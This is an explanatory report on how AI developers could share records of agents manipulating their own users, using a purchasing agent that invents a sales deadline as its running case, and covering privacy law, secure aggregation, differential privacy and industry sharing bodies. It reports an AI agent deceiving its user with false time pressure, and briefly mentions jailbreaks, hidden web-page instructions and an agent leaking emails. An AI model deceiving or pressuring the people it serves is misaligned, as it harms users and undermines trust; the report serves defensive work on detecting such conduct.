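The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. Pseudonymised data falls between the two, because a code has replaced the name but someone can still reverse the change. *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union case, concerned comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body handling the failure, had passed pseudonymised comments to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the people who wrote them.

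The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. If a recipient has no realistic way to identify the people, the data may be anonymous for that recipient. But the SRB still had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether that organisation can identify the commenters. The Court also held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expressed it, which is another reason to paraphrase users instead of quoting them.

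The case arose under the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, but the EDPB applies the reasoning to the GDPR. A developer that keeps the clinic's trace and can match the record to it should therefore treat the record as personal data, even though the same record may be anonymous for a rival developer. The developer that keeps the trace should mention the pool in its privacy notice before the manager starts her session.

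The EDPB's draft limits how far a pool can rely on this. If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the record on, and the next recipient may be able to identify the manager, the record counts as personal data for both of them. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equal to a ban in law. Since many companies would read the pool, the safest course is to assess each record as if it were held by the member best able to identify the user. In the clinic's case, that member could be the developer whose model runs the supplier's sales agent.

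These rules are still a draft, and the consultation on them closed on October 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation*. The EU is also revising the GDPR. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October that member states had agreed to keep the current definition of personal data and to add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

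Purpose limitation, another GDPR principle, bars an organisation from reusing personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose it collected the data for. The manager gave the agent her messages so that it could buy an X-ray machine. Checking the session for faults in the agent is fairly close to that purpose, but sharing the session with rival companies is further from it. Removing her details first does not avoid the problem, because the EDPB regards anonymisation as a use of personal data that needs its own legal basis. It presumes that the original basis carries over only if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes.

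Many developers would probably rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis. This requires a genuine and lawful interest, a use of data that is necessary for it, and a judgement that the users' own interests do not outweigh it. Protecting people from manipulation is a strong interest, but sharing a trace is hard to justify as necessary when a description would be enough. Health data needs a further exemption, which legitimate interest does not provide, so the developer should remove the partner's illness from the record as early as possible.

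### US law and business customers

In the United States, the main limit on disclosing messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that provide communication services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored messages, with exceptions that include consent and protecting the provider's own rights or property. Federal law defines contents to include the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, so a close paraphrase could count too.

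How the Act applies to agents is uncertain. An agent that stores and sends a user's email resembles the services Congress had in mind. When a user writes to the agent itself, the developer could argue that it is the intended recipient and may therefore consent to disclosure. Describing the agent's behaviour without revealing anything from the user's messages carries much less risk. Congress later passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove legal barriers to sharing signs of cyberattacks, but an agent pressuring its own user to act quickly is unlikely to count as a cyberattack.

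Business customers' contracts may forbid a developer from using their sessions for anything except providing the service. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, as did Anthropic's pilot. These exclusions cover companies that connect their own software directly to the model, as many makers of agents do. A pool with the same exclusions would miss much of the evidence about deployed agents.

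Suppose a software firm rents the model and sells the clinic its purchasing agent. Under the GDPR, the developer would usually handle the sessions on the firm's behalf and could use them only as the firm instructs. If the contract forbids any other use, the developer cannot redact the sessions in order to share them, because redaction is itself a use.

The developer could ask the firm for permission that covers only tactic records. It could also give the firm a detector to run on the firm's own systems, so that the firm decides what to submit. If the firm refuses both, the developer can still use made-up purchases to test whether its model invents deadlines. It should tell the pool which customers its counts leave out, so that nobody mistakes missing sessions for an absence of manipulation.

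### Description, re-creation or questions

Sharing only a description, such as the repaired example, exposes users least. Another developer can search its own traffic for the pattern but has no session to test its detector on. It also cannot recover a detail that the first developer removed without realizing it mattered.

A synthetic re-creation, an invented session that shows the same tactic, fills part of that gap. It might involve a bakery buying an oven. The developer should have a model write it from the repaired record alone, because a model that has read the trace may copy from it. The developer can then run its agent on the new session 100 times. If the agent invents a deadline in about 30 runs, as it did in the reruns of the clinic's session, the re-creation has probably kept what triggers the tactic. If it invents one in only three runs, the trigger may have included something the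 developer removed, perhaps the partner's illness.

Artificial sessions are already common in privacy research. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 of them to test how accurately Clio sorted topics, and the medical conversations in the attack on Clio came from synthetic patient records. But these sessions did not start from real users' traces, so they don't show how much personal detail a re-creation would carry over. A re-creation also needs a clear label, or another developer may count it as a new case.

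The remaining option is to keep the trace at the developer and answer questions about it. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside teams wrote the questions and never saw a Claude user's conversation. With this approach, researchers can ask about details that nobody thought to put in a record. But the pilot was slow, and Anthropic called the work resource-intensive. The partnerships began in February 2026, and when Anthropic published early results in August, two of the three teams were still writing up their work. Errors were also hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. The teams had tested their questions on public chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

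Repeated questions about the same traces could also gradually identify a user. Each study in the pilot drew its own sample, and Anthropic says it would revisit its privacy assumptions if several studies used the same one. Developers investigating a rare tactic would keep returning to the same few traces, so they would have to retain them. The Shared AI Findings Exchange asks its members to preserve evidence, but keeping the traces weakens a claim of legitimate interest, since the EDPB counts prompt deletion of the original data in a developer's favour.

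For most tactics, it should be enough to give every member a description and to give a re-creation to those who want to test their defences. Questions are worth asking when the re-creation fails. For example, if the agent stops inventing deadlines once the illness is removed, another developer could ask how often illness came up in sessions with this tactic. The first developer could answer with a count if enough users were involved.

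## Combining counts and matching records across developers

Suppose the developer of the clinic's purchasing agent shares its repaired description of the invented deadline, and four rivals search their own traffic for the same tactic. Over one quarter, the five developers count 14, 9, 21, 6 and 10 affected users. None reaches a minimum count of 25 alone, but together they have 60. They need to add their counts before anyone can decide whether to release the result, but each may be unwilling to show the others how often its agents pressure people.

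Developers may also want to match details. For example, two developers might suspect that the same fraudulent payee has tricked both companies' agents, or that two differently worded descriptions refer to the same tactic.

### A host that sees everything

The simplest arrangement is for every developer to send its counts and records to one trusted host, which adds the counts and compares the descriptions. The host's staff can notice that "false expiry time" and "invented deadline" mean the same thing, and they can ask a developer about an odd entry. This arrangement needs very little computing.

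This arrangement protects the developers from one another but not from the host. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) argues that raw data becomes a liability as soon as it reaches a central server, because the operator has to secure it and worry about breaches and subpoenas. If the developers send only repaired descriptions and totals, a breach would mainly embarrass them. If they also send account identifiers so that the host can remove duplicates, a breach would reveal which people the agents had manipulated.

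### Adding counts in secret

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets several parties compute the sum of their numbers without revealing the individual numbers. The usual method is additive secret sharing, in which each party splits its number into random-looking pieces.

For example, three developers have counts of 4, 7 and 2, and there are two servers under separate management. Every sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 101, so 105 becomes 4. Each developer sends server 1 a random number from 0 to 100, and sends server 2 the number that, added to the first, gives its true count.

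| Developer | Count | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 63 | 42 |
| B | 7 | 35 | 73 |
| C | 2 | 77 | 26 |
| Server's total (remainder) | | 74 | 40 |

Each server publishes only its total. The two totals add up to 114, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 101, and 13 is the sum of the developers' counts, 4, 7 and 2. Server 1 has seen only 63, 35 and 77, which are random and reveal nothing about the counts. The two servers could recover developer A's count only by combining 63 and 42.

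*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) builds on this scheme, in which a single contributor can ruin the total by sending arbitrary numbers without either server detecting it. In Prio, each contributor also sends the servers pieces of a proof that its number is within the allowed range, and the servers check the proof together without learning the number. In a test with five servers, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy protection, while a comparable system with conventional proofs was 267 times slower. Prio keeps the inputs private if at least one server is honest, but it guarantees a correct total only if all of them are.

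An internet standard based on this approach is in progress. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two servers. The companion specification for the proofs, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), was still a draft in August.

A pool with a few contributors and a few hundred tactics would need little computing power. Finding a second organisation to run a server is harder. Jones and Geoghegan consider this the obstacle that stopped most earlier projects, though they have an interest in saying so, since the nonprofit ISRG offers to run one of the two servers as a service.

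Secure aggregation also hides less when there are few contributors. With a million people's answers, the total reveals almost nothing about any one person. In the pool of five, the developer that counted 21 can subtract that from the total of 60 and learn that the others counted 39. If four developers shared their counts with each other, they could work out the fifth's exactly. No choice of servers prevents this, because the four need only the published total and their own counts.

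### Why hashing is not enough

Developers can add their counts together once they agree on what to count. To find out whether two of them have encountered the same account, web address or phrase, they have to compare individual items, and people often suggest exchanging hashes to do this. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same string. Nobody can run the function backwards to recover the text.

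An attacker can recover hashed data without reversing the hash function, by hashing guesses and checking for matches. A British mobile number has nine digits after the initial 07, which leaves a billion possibilities. A modern graphics card can hash all of them in seconds, which lets the attacker identify every number on a hashed list. Email addresses are harder to enumerate, but leaked lists contain billions of them. Short phrases are no safer, since a language model can produce millions of likely ways to say that an offer is about to end.

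The developers could mix a secret key into every hash. That would stop outsiders from testing guesses about users, but every developer would hold the key and could test guesses about its rivals' users. If only the host held the key, the host could still test guesses.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection is a protocol that lets parties learn which items they have in common and nothing about the rest. It avoids the weakness of hashing because no party can fully scramble an item on its own.

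In a common version, each developer has a secret exponent. Suppose A's is 3 and B's is 5, a public rule turns the fraudulent payee's account number into 8, and each result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. A computes 8³ = 512, which leaves 6, and sends the 6 to B. B computes 6⁵ = 7,776, which leaves 2. B also computes 8⁵ = 32,768, which leaves 16, and sends the 16 to A. A computes 16³ = 4,096, which also leaves 2. The results agree because the order of the exponents doesn't matter, so both developers learn that the payee is on both lists. A payee on only one list would produce a number with no match.

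Real systems use far larger numbers, so that nobody can work out an exponent from the messages. An eavesdropper who guesses the account number cannot test the guess without the exponents.

A member can still test guesses about who is on another member's list by putting them on its own. If a developer entered the phone numbers of a million strangers, the protocol would reveal which of them were on its rival's list of manipulated users. The pool would therefore have to limit the length of lists and the number of queries. *Privacy Preserving Randomized Controlled Trials*, which describes a protocol for two companies to analyse an experiment jointly, adds access checks, rate limits and random noise to the output for a similar reason.

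Private set intersection works well for matching details that belong to an attacker, such as a payee's account or the address of a page with hidden instructions, but less well for details about users. The clinic's developer and the developer of the supplier's sales agent could use the quotation number to discover that they have records from two sides of the same transaction, but the match would also point both companies to the same manager. A variant that reveals only the number of matches would expose less.

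The five developers could use the same method to find people they have counted more than once. Their total of 60 might include as few as 21 people, if everyone on the shorter lists also appears on the longest. But removing duplicates would mean running the identities of manipulated users through a protocol among rivals, and would make the warning only slightly more precise. Leaving the duplicates in and allowing for them when adding noise would usually be better.

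### Matching tactics that agents reword

Exact matching is of little use for the tactics themselves, because agents write new sentences each time. One agent may tell its user that a quotation expires at six, and another may warn that the supplier can't hold the price past close of business. The two sentences have different hashes, so private set intersection would report no match.

Developers could match the labels in their tactic records, but reviewers often disagree about labels. Developers could also compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that systems such as Clio use to represent the meaning of a text. A program measures the angle between two embeddings and treats a small angle as a sign of similar meaning. The developers have to use the same embedding model and choose a cutoff for the angle. A strict cutoff misses reworded cases, and a loose one matches invented deadlines with real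 ones, since both kinds of text mention time running out.

An embedding can reveal the text it was made from. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained an attack to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 samples in each category. The attack recovered 47.4 percent of health-related instructions and 24.5 percent of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, from the embeddings of one commercial model, text-embedding-3-small. They tested only one attack configuration, and longer texts may be harder to recover word for word. But a one-sentence description of a tactic is about as long as their samples, and an attacker may need to recover only the name of an illness.

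A pool would also give attackers much of what they need. According to the survey in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every known attack of this sort requires either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. All members of a pool would have access to the model, because they would need to use the same one for their embeddings to be comparable.

Adding noise to the embeddings may not protect the text, because *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that trains a model to remove such noise and then reconstructs the text. A safer rule is to make embeddings only from repaired records, never from traces. An attacker who reversed one would then get a description that the developer was already willing to share.

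### Secure hardware

Developers can run a program on their combined data in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps the data from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the program's memory and can produce a signed statement of which program is running.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which Google uses to study how people use its AI features. A user's device first checks that the programs allowed to process its data appear in a public log. It then encrypts the data and attaches a policy that names those programs. A key service, also on secure hardware, gives the decryption key only to a program that the policy names. A language model then sorts each upload into a category, and the system adds noise to the totals before any analyst sees them. Outsiders can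 inspect the published code to check what the system does.

The main attraction of such hardware for a pool is that it can run a language model on full sentences. The model could detect whether two reworded messages use the same tactic, which neither secret sharing nor private set intersection can practically do. The developers would have to trust the chip maker and agree on the program, and the program's output would need the same scrutiny as any other release.

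The hardware has known weaknesses. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the length of encrypted data, a program's timing and its pattern of memory access can leak information. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to record encrypted data and build a dictionary linking it to the original values. SecurityWeek reported that the attack costs less than $1,000 in ordinary parts. It works against Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies Cheu and colleagues name as the basis of such systems. In its *TEE.fail* announcement (2025), Intel acknowledged the research but kept such physical attacks outside the scope of what its hardware is meant to withstand.

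Because an attacker needs physical access to the machine, no contributor should house it, and neither should any host that the contributors do not trust with the data. Gekker and colleagues found that experts ranked secure hardware fourth in importance among AI security priorities, but that ranking concerned protecting AI companies' own assets, such as model weights, code and data.

### How much noise hides one person

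Even when these methods hide the inputs, the result can expose someone. If the pool publishes a total of 60 one day and 61 the next, and an observer knows that only the clinic's manager used an agent in between, the observer learns that an agent manipulated her. Differential privacy limits this kind of inference by adding random noise to the published results.

The definition compares two versions of the data, one with a given person and one without her. A publishing method satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every possible set of results,

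Pr(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without her data),

and the same holds with the two versions swapped. With ε = 1, her presence can make any result at most about 2.7 times more or less likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

For counts, the standard method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. Its scale follows a simple rule:

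noise scale = sensitivity / ε,

where the sensitivity is the most that one person can change the published total. If the scale is b, the standard deviation is about 1.41 × b, and the chance that the noise exceeds a positive number t is ½ × e^(−t/b).

The same person may use agents from all five developers and appear in every count, so the sensitivity is 5. With ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 5 and a standard deviation of about 7.1. The published total would usually fall between the low fifties and the high sixties, which is accurate enough to show that the tactic is widespread.

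Suppose the pool releases a tactic only if its noisy total is at least 30. It will miss the invented deadline if the noise is below −30, which has a probability of ½ × e^(−6), or about 0.1 percent. A pattern that comes from one person and is counted once by each developer has a true total of 5. The pool will release it only if the noise is at least 25, which has a probability of ½ × e^(−5), or about 0.3 percent.

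Noise also makes it less effective to plant fake users to push a group just up to its minimum size. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether agents from all five developers used the tactic on a certain person, and plants 25 fake cases so that the person's five entries would bring the total to exactly 30. Without noise, the pool would publish the tactic only if she was in the data, so the attacker would know for certain. With noise, the pool publishes it 50 percent of the time if she is in the data and 18 percent of the time if she isn't, which gives the attacker a clue but no proof. Someone who uses only one developer's agents is better protected. If the attacker plants 29 fakes so that her single entry would make 30, the pool publishes the tactic 50 percent of the time with her entry and 41 percent without it.

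The total amount of noise depends on who adds it. A trusted host can add it once. If the five developers trust nobody and each adds noise of scale 5 to its own count, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 15.8, and the chance of missing the tactic rises from 0.1 percent to about 3 percent. With secure aggregation, each developer can add a smaller share of noise, so that the shares combine to roughly the amount a trusted host would add. But each developer knows its own share and can subtract it, so the shares have to be somewhat larger if some developers might collude.

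Noise of this size protects users but not developers. It would blur the difference between totals of 60 and 65, but four colluding developers could still tell whether the fifth had counted 6 users or 60.

### Several tactics and weekly releases

The guarantee covers everything the pool publishes about a person, so each further release weakens it. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of the releases add up. If the pool publishes counts for 20 tactics with noise of scale 5, and one person may appear under all 20 at all five developers, the total ε is 20. A factor of e^20, about 485 million, offers no meaningful protection in the worst case.

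To bring the total back to 1, the pool could increase the noise or limit how often each person counts. The table shows how each choice would affect a tactic with a true total of 60 and a release threshold of 30.

| What the pool publishes | Most one person can change | Standard deviation of noise | Chance of missing the tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tactic | 5 | 7.1 | 0.1% |
| 20 tactics, no limit per person | 100 | 141 | 37% |
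| 20 tactics, each developer counts a person under at most two | 10 | 14.1 | 2.5% |

The limit of two distorts the counts much less than the extra noise does. But it leaves out some cases from people who encountered many tactics, and those people may be especially vulnerable to manipulation.

A pool that chose its limit by inspecting real users' data could leak information through the limit. Cheu and colleagues give an example in which a system sets the limit at the 83rd percentile of the number of groups people belong to. An attacker surrounds one woman's data with 99 planted entries, chosen so that the limit is 2 if she belongs to an embarrassing group and 1 if she does not. Their system therefore also adds noise when it chooses the limit. A pool with few members could more easily fix the limit in advance.

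Weekly releases cause the same difficulty over time. If one person can appear in each of a quarter's 13 weekly totals, the total ε reaches 13 unless the pool adds more noise. Each developer could instead count a user only in the first week she encounters the tactic. Noise of scale 5 would then cover the whole quarter with ε = 1. However, 60 cases spread over 13 weeks average fewer than five a week, which is less than the noise. Adding the 13 noisy totals would not recover the quarterly figure accurately either, because their combined noise has a standard deviation of about 25. Rare tactics therefore need a longer reporting period, though weekly totals make sense for common ones.

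Someone also has to track how much of its privacy budget the pool has used. In Google's system, the key service does this automatically and blocks a result if an upload has already reached its limit. But when Cheu and colleagues described the system, it counted each upload as a separate unit, so a person who uploaded data every week had protection for each upload but not necessarily for all of them together. They planned to let analysts choose a unit such as one user's data over a week. A pool should define its unit as one person's data over a stated period, and publish both the period and the total ε.

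The calculations so far assume that the pool has a fixed list of tactics. If the labels come from users' sessions, an unusual label can reveal a session just by appearing. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a single company to find new topics under differential privacy. A language model picks out a few keywords from each conversation. The system adds noise to the number of conversations with each keyword and discards keywords whose noisy count is below a threshold. A model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords. The privacy guarantee has a second parameter, δ (delta), which is a small allowance on top of the usual bound.

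Cohen and colleagues avoid embeddings because grouping them under differential privacy tends to break down when ε is small. They report that *Urania* (2025), which groups by embeddings, could not produce a reasonable number of groups at such values. Their own system produces broader topics as the noise increases. In a pool, a tactic could appear only as "time pressure", without the detail that the expiry time was invented. A tactic that only three users have encountered would almost certainly stay hidden, by design.

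### Results from real use and from trials

Secret sharing has worked on a large scale for phone and browser statistics. In 2020, ISRG, Apple, Google and two research organisations used Prio to measure how well phone alerts about exposure to Covid-19 were working (Geoghegan 2022, *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*). By December 2021 the service had processed more than 12 billion measurements, according to ISRG. Its successor, Divvi Up, collects statistics from Mozilla's Firefox browser and other applications. Jones and Geoghegan report that Divvi Up handled over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, with peaks above 450 million in a week.

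These systems count things that engineers have defined in advance, such as users who encountered a certain error. A browser can detect an error reliably, but a developer first has to judge whether an agent invented a deadline. The deployments are therefore good evidence that developers could add up their counts privately, but they don't show whether those counts would be accurate.

Financial crime is a closer comparison, because the signs of fraud are spread across competing banks. Most trials in this field have used federated learning, in which a shared model trains on each bank's data locally and only updates or intermediate results leave the bank. The British and American governments ran prize competitions for such methods, with a combined fund of $1.6 million. In the first phase, NIST (the US standards agency) and its partners chose 12 winning papers from 76 entries. In the last phase,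 teams of attackers tried to extract the training data, and how well the entries resisted determined the final winners, according to the UK government's *At Summit for Democracy, the United Kingdom and the United States Announce Winners* (2023).

In *HybridFL*, Khan, ten Thij and colleagues (2026) later measured how much combining data helps, using the artificial payment data that the payment network SWIFT had made for the prizes. The data cover about 810,000 transactions and ten banks, with one suspicious transaction for roughly every 900 legitimate ones. At a fixed cutoff, a model with only the payment network's data caught 19 percent of the suspicious transactions. A federated model that also used the banks' account information caught 75 percent, and a model with all the data in one place caught 82 percent. The three models scored 0.65, 0.78 and 0.84 on a measure that covers all cutoffs,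 where 1 is perfect.

The federated model gained most of the benefit of full pooling, in a setup similar to two developers holding different halves of one conversation. But the banks send embeddings of their account data to the payment network, and Khan and colleagues left the question of what those embeddings reveal to later work. Adding noise could reduce the gain. In *Starlit* (2024), a joint British prize winner, the banks randomly altered some of the warning flags on accounts before sharing them. Even a slightly higher chance of flagging a clean account made the model noticeably worse. As with detectors for rare tactics, a low rate of false flags can still produce more false flags than true ones.

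Payment networks and central banks have reported similar gains. Swift (2025) worked with 13 financial institutions on ten million artificial transactions and found that a jointly trained model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. In a separate experiment, institutions checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with one another in real time. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) built artificial data containing money laundering patterns for 29 financial institutions in six countries. Its *Project Aurora Phase 2* reports that analysis across institutions detected three times as much laundering and cut false alarms by up to 80 percent.

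All of these financial results come from artificial data in which the crimes were defined in advance. Swift planned to use real transactions in its next phase. The results consistently support combining evidence, but the size of the gain may not carry over to manipulation by agents, because developers still lack an agreed definition of false urgency, whereas banks agree on what an account and a payment are.

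### False counts and unfamiliar tactics

None of these methods can check that an input is true. In Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's example of cars reporting their speeds, Prio can reject 100,000 km/h as impossible, but it cannot detect a faulty car that reports 60 km/h when it is doing 90. Similarly, a developer may report six affected users because its detector missed fifty others, or zero because it never looked. An outsider may also have planted the sessions behind a count. Privacy makes such errors harder to notice, since a host that sees only the total cannot question a developer whose figure looks wrong.

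A count also doesn't explain a new tactic. Developers can use secret sharing to add up cases of an invented deadline only after someone has read a trace, recognised what the agent did and described it to the others. The total of 60 doesn't show what triggers the tactic or what stops it, so developers would still need to exchange readable descriptions. The host could hold these openly while the counts go through secure aggregation. If the total then jumped from 60 to 200, an analyst would need new descriptions from the developers to find out whether their agents had changed their approach or had met more users who hesitated.

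## Choosing who runs the pool and who may join

Developers can hide their counts from a pool's host, but the host still has to receive the readable descriptions, check them and pass them on. The pool's founders have to choose that host and agree on who may join, who pays, what members must contribute, who may read each record, what readers may do with it, and what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

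### How banks share warnings

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit that has served financial firms since 1999. Banks, insurers and payment companies can join. Dues rise in tiers with a firm's size, so a small credit union pays far less than a global bank.

A bank that receives a new kind of fraudulent email can report it through a secure portal, under its own name or anonymously. FS-ISAC's analysts check the report, compare it with others, judge how serious the threat is and send members a warning with advice. A small bank can therefore use the warning even if it has no analysts of its own.

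This checking has become harder since AI tools began producing reports in bulk. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes a complaint by Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. He called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Reports and enquiries to the team behind the encryption library OpenSSL rose from about nine a month to about 70.

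Developers searching their traffic with similar detectors would send a pool many duplicates too. Unlike repeat reports of a software flaw, which add little, repeat reports of a manipulation tactic, such as inventing a deadline, are evidence of how common it is. The host's analysts should therefore merge duplicate descriptions and record how many reports each tactic received.

Anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects banks. An anonymous report to FS-ISAC could have come from any of thousands of firms. In a pool of six developers, each member would have only five others to suspect, and the agent's tools or phrasing might identify the contributor. The host can rewrite a record in neutral language, but rivals would probably still guess who sent it.

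FS-ISAC uses the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that security teams use worldwide, to control who sees a warning. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender. The table gives the levels in the current version, with examples of how a pool of manipulation tactics could use them.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
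|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it, such as the people in a meeting | An attack on one developer's agents that is still under way |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The circumstances that trigger a tactic |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know | The address of a web page with hidden instructions for agents |
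| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | The repaired description of the invented deadline |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to confirm an agent's deadlines with the seller |

The choice between the two AMBER levels could affect whether a record counts as anonymous in Europe, because the EDPB's draft considers who a recipient is likely to pass it to. A label that restricts the record to one company helps, provided the company obeys it.

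TLP is a convention and can't prevent a recipient from forwarding a document. It also covers only who may see information, so a pool needs a separate agreement on what members may do with it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The nearest thing to a working pool among AI developers is the agreement that the Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025. Working out its scope and legal protections took about a year, even with so few firms. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts sharing to members and to three categories of information:

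- vulnerabilities, which are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards);
- threats, which are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

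Attacks on agents fit these categories well. The researcher who got 124 email records out of the agent Ash exploited a weakness, as would an outsider who hid instructions in a web page. The invented deadline fits much less well. A member could argue that lying to a user is a flaw in an agent's intended functionality, but the Forum's examples of flaws all concern attacks or attempts to bypass safeguards. The Forum also describes the agreement as narrow and meant for managing risks to national security and public safety, and a case about a veterinary clinic's X-ray machine poses little risk to either. An ability to manipulate people on a large scale might count as a capability of concern, although the Forum doesn't list it. Unless the members add a category, a cautious company lawyer would probably keep most cases of agents manipulating their own users out of the exchange.

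The agreement's rules on use would need less change. According to the Frontier Model Forum, members may use what they receive for nine safety and security purposes: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, writing safety guidance, monitoring for misuse and odd behaviour, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. A developer could therefore train its purchasing agent not to invent deadlines, or build a detector for invented deadlines.

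A company that joined the pool could not use the record to make a sales agent more persuasive. This restriction is important for manipulation because a description of a tactic that works also shows how to use it. The restriction would be difficult to enforce, since rivals can't see what goes into a company's training data.

The Frontier Model Forum has published little about the results of its information exchange. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements across member firms. Neither document gives the number of reports, members' response times or an example of a fix, so an outsider cannot judge how much the exchange achieves.

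The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that says it intends to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. Its members currently do not include xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers of the leading open models. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He has an interest in that conclusion, but the year that six firms spent negotiating supports it.

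### The SAFE draft

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would admit many more kinds of organisation, including companies that deploy agents, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises neutral governance, in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings.

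Members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no authorisation. They would also report certain near misses. For each incident, they would preserve the prompts, traces and tool calls, along with the identities, permissions and credentials involved.

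The draft sets a timetable:

| Time limit | Member's duty |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

Ash's release of private emails would fall within these rules. The clinic's case probably would not, because the purchasing agent didn't break into or leak anything. SAFE could cover such cases by adding deception of users to its list of reportable events. One of its existing rules would help: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A developer could report the invented deadline without settling whether its model meant to deceive anyone.

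The four-day limit would be harder to apply to manipulation. A break-in usually has a recognisable moment of discovery, but a reviewer of suspected manipulation may need weeks to rerun a session and rule out a misreading. A pool could count the four days from when a reviewer confirms the tactic, and set a shorter limit for ongoing attacks.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the Open Secure AI Alliance when it published its draft SAFE guidelines on August 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). These companies have some of the largest stores of traces. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Cybersecurity Dive said it was unclear how much traction the guidelines would get. At the start of September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as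 a request for comments, so the reporting duties were still only proposals.

The alliance includes companies that run agents at scale. Uber, for example, has given it a system that reconstructs the chain of events behind an agent's actions, which Uber uses on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. A company like this can look for manipulation in its own traffic without waiting for the model's developer to do so.

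### Government bodies

The American government proposed an ISAC for AI in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan gave the job jointly to the White House's cyber office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In early February 2026 the ISAC had still not been set up. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no known timeline.

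Officials worried about duplicating what private bodies already do. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* had argued for using existing centres, and IT-ISAC is one of them.

In July 2026 the administration launched Gold Eagle. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI. The White House (2026) reported that the group was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

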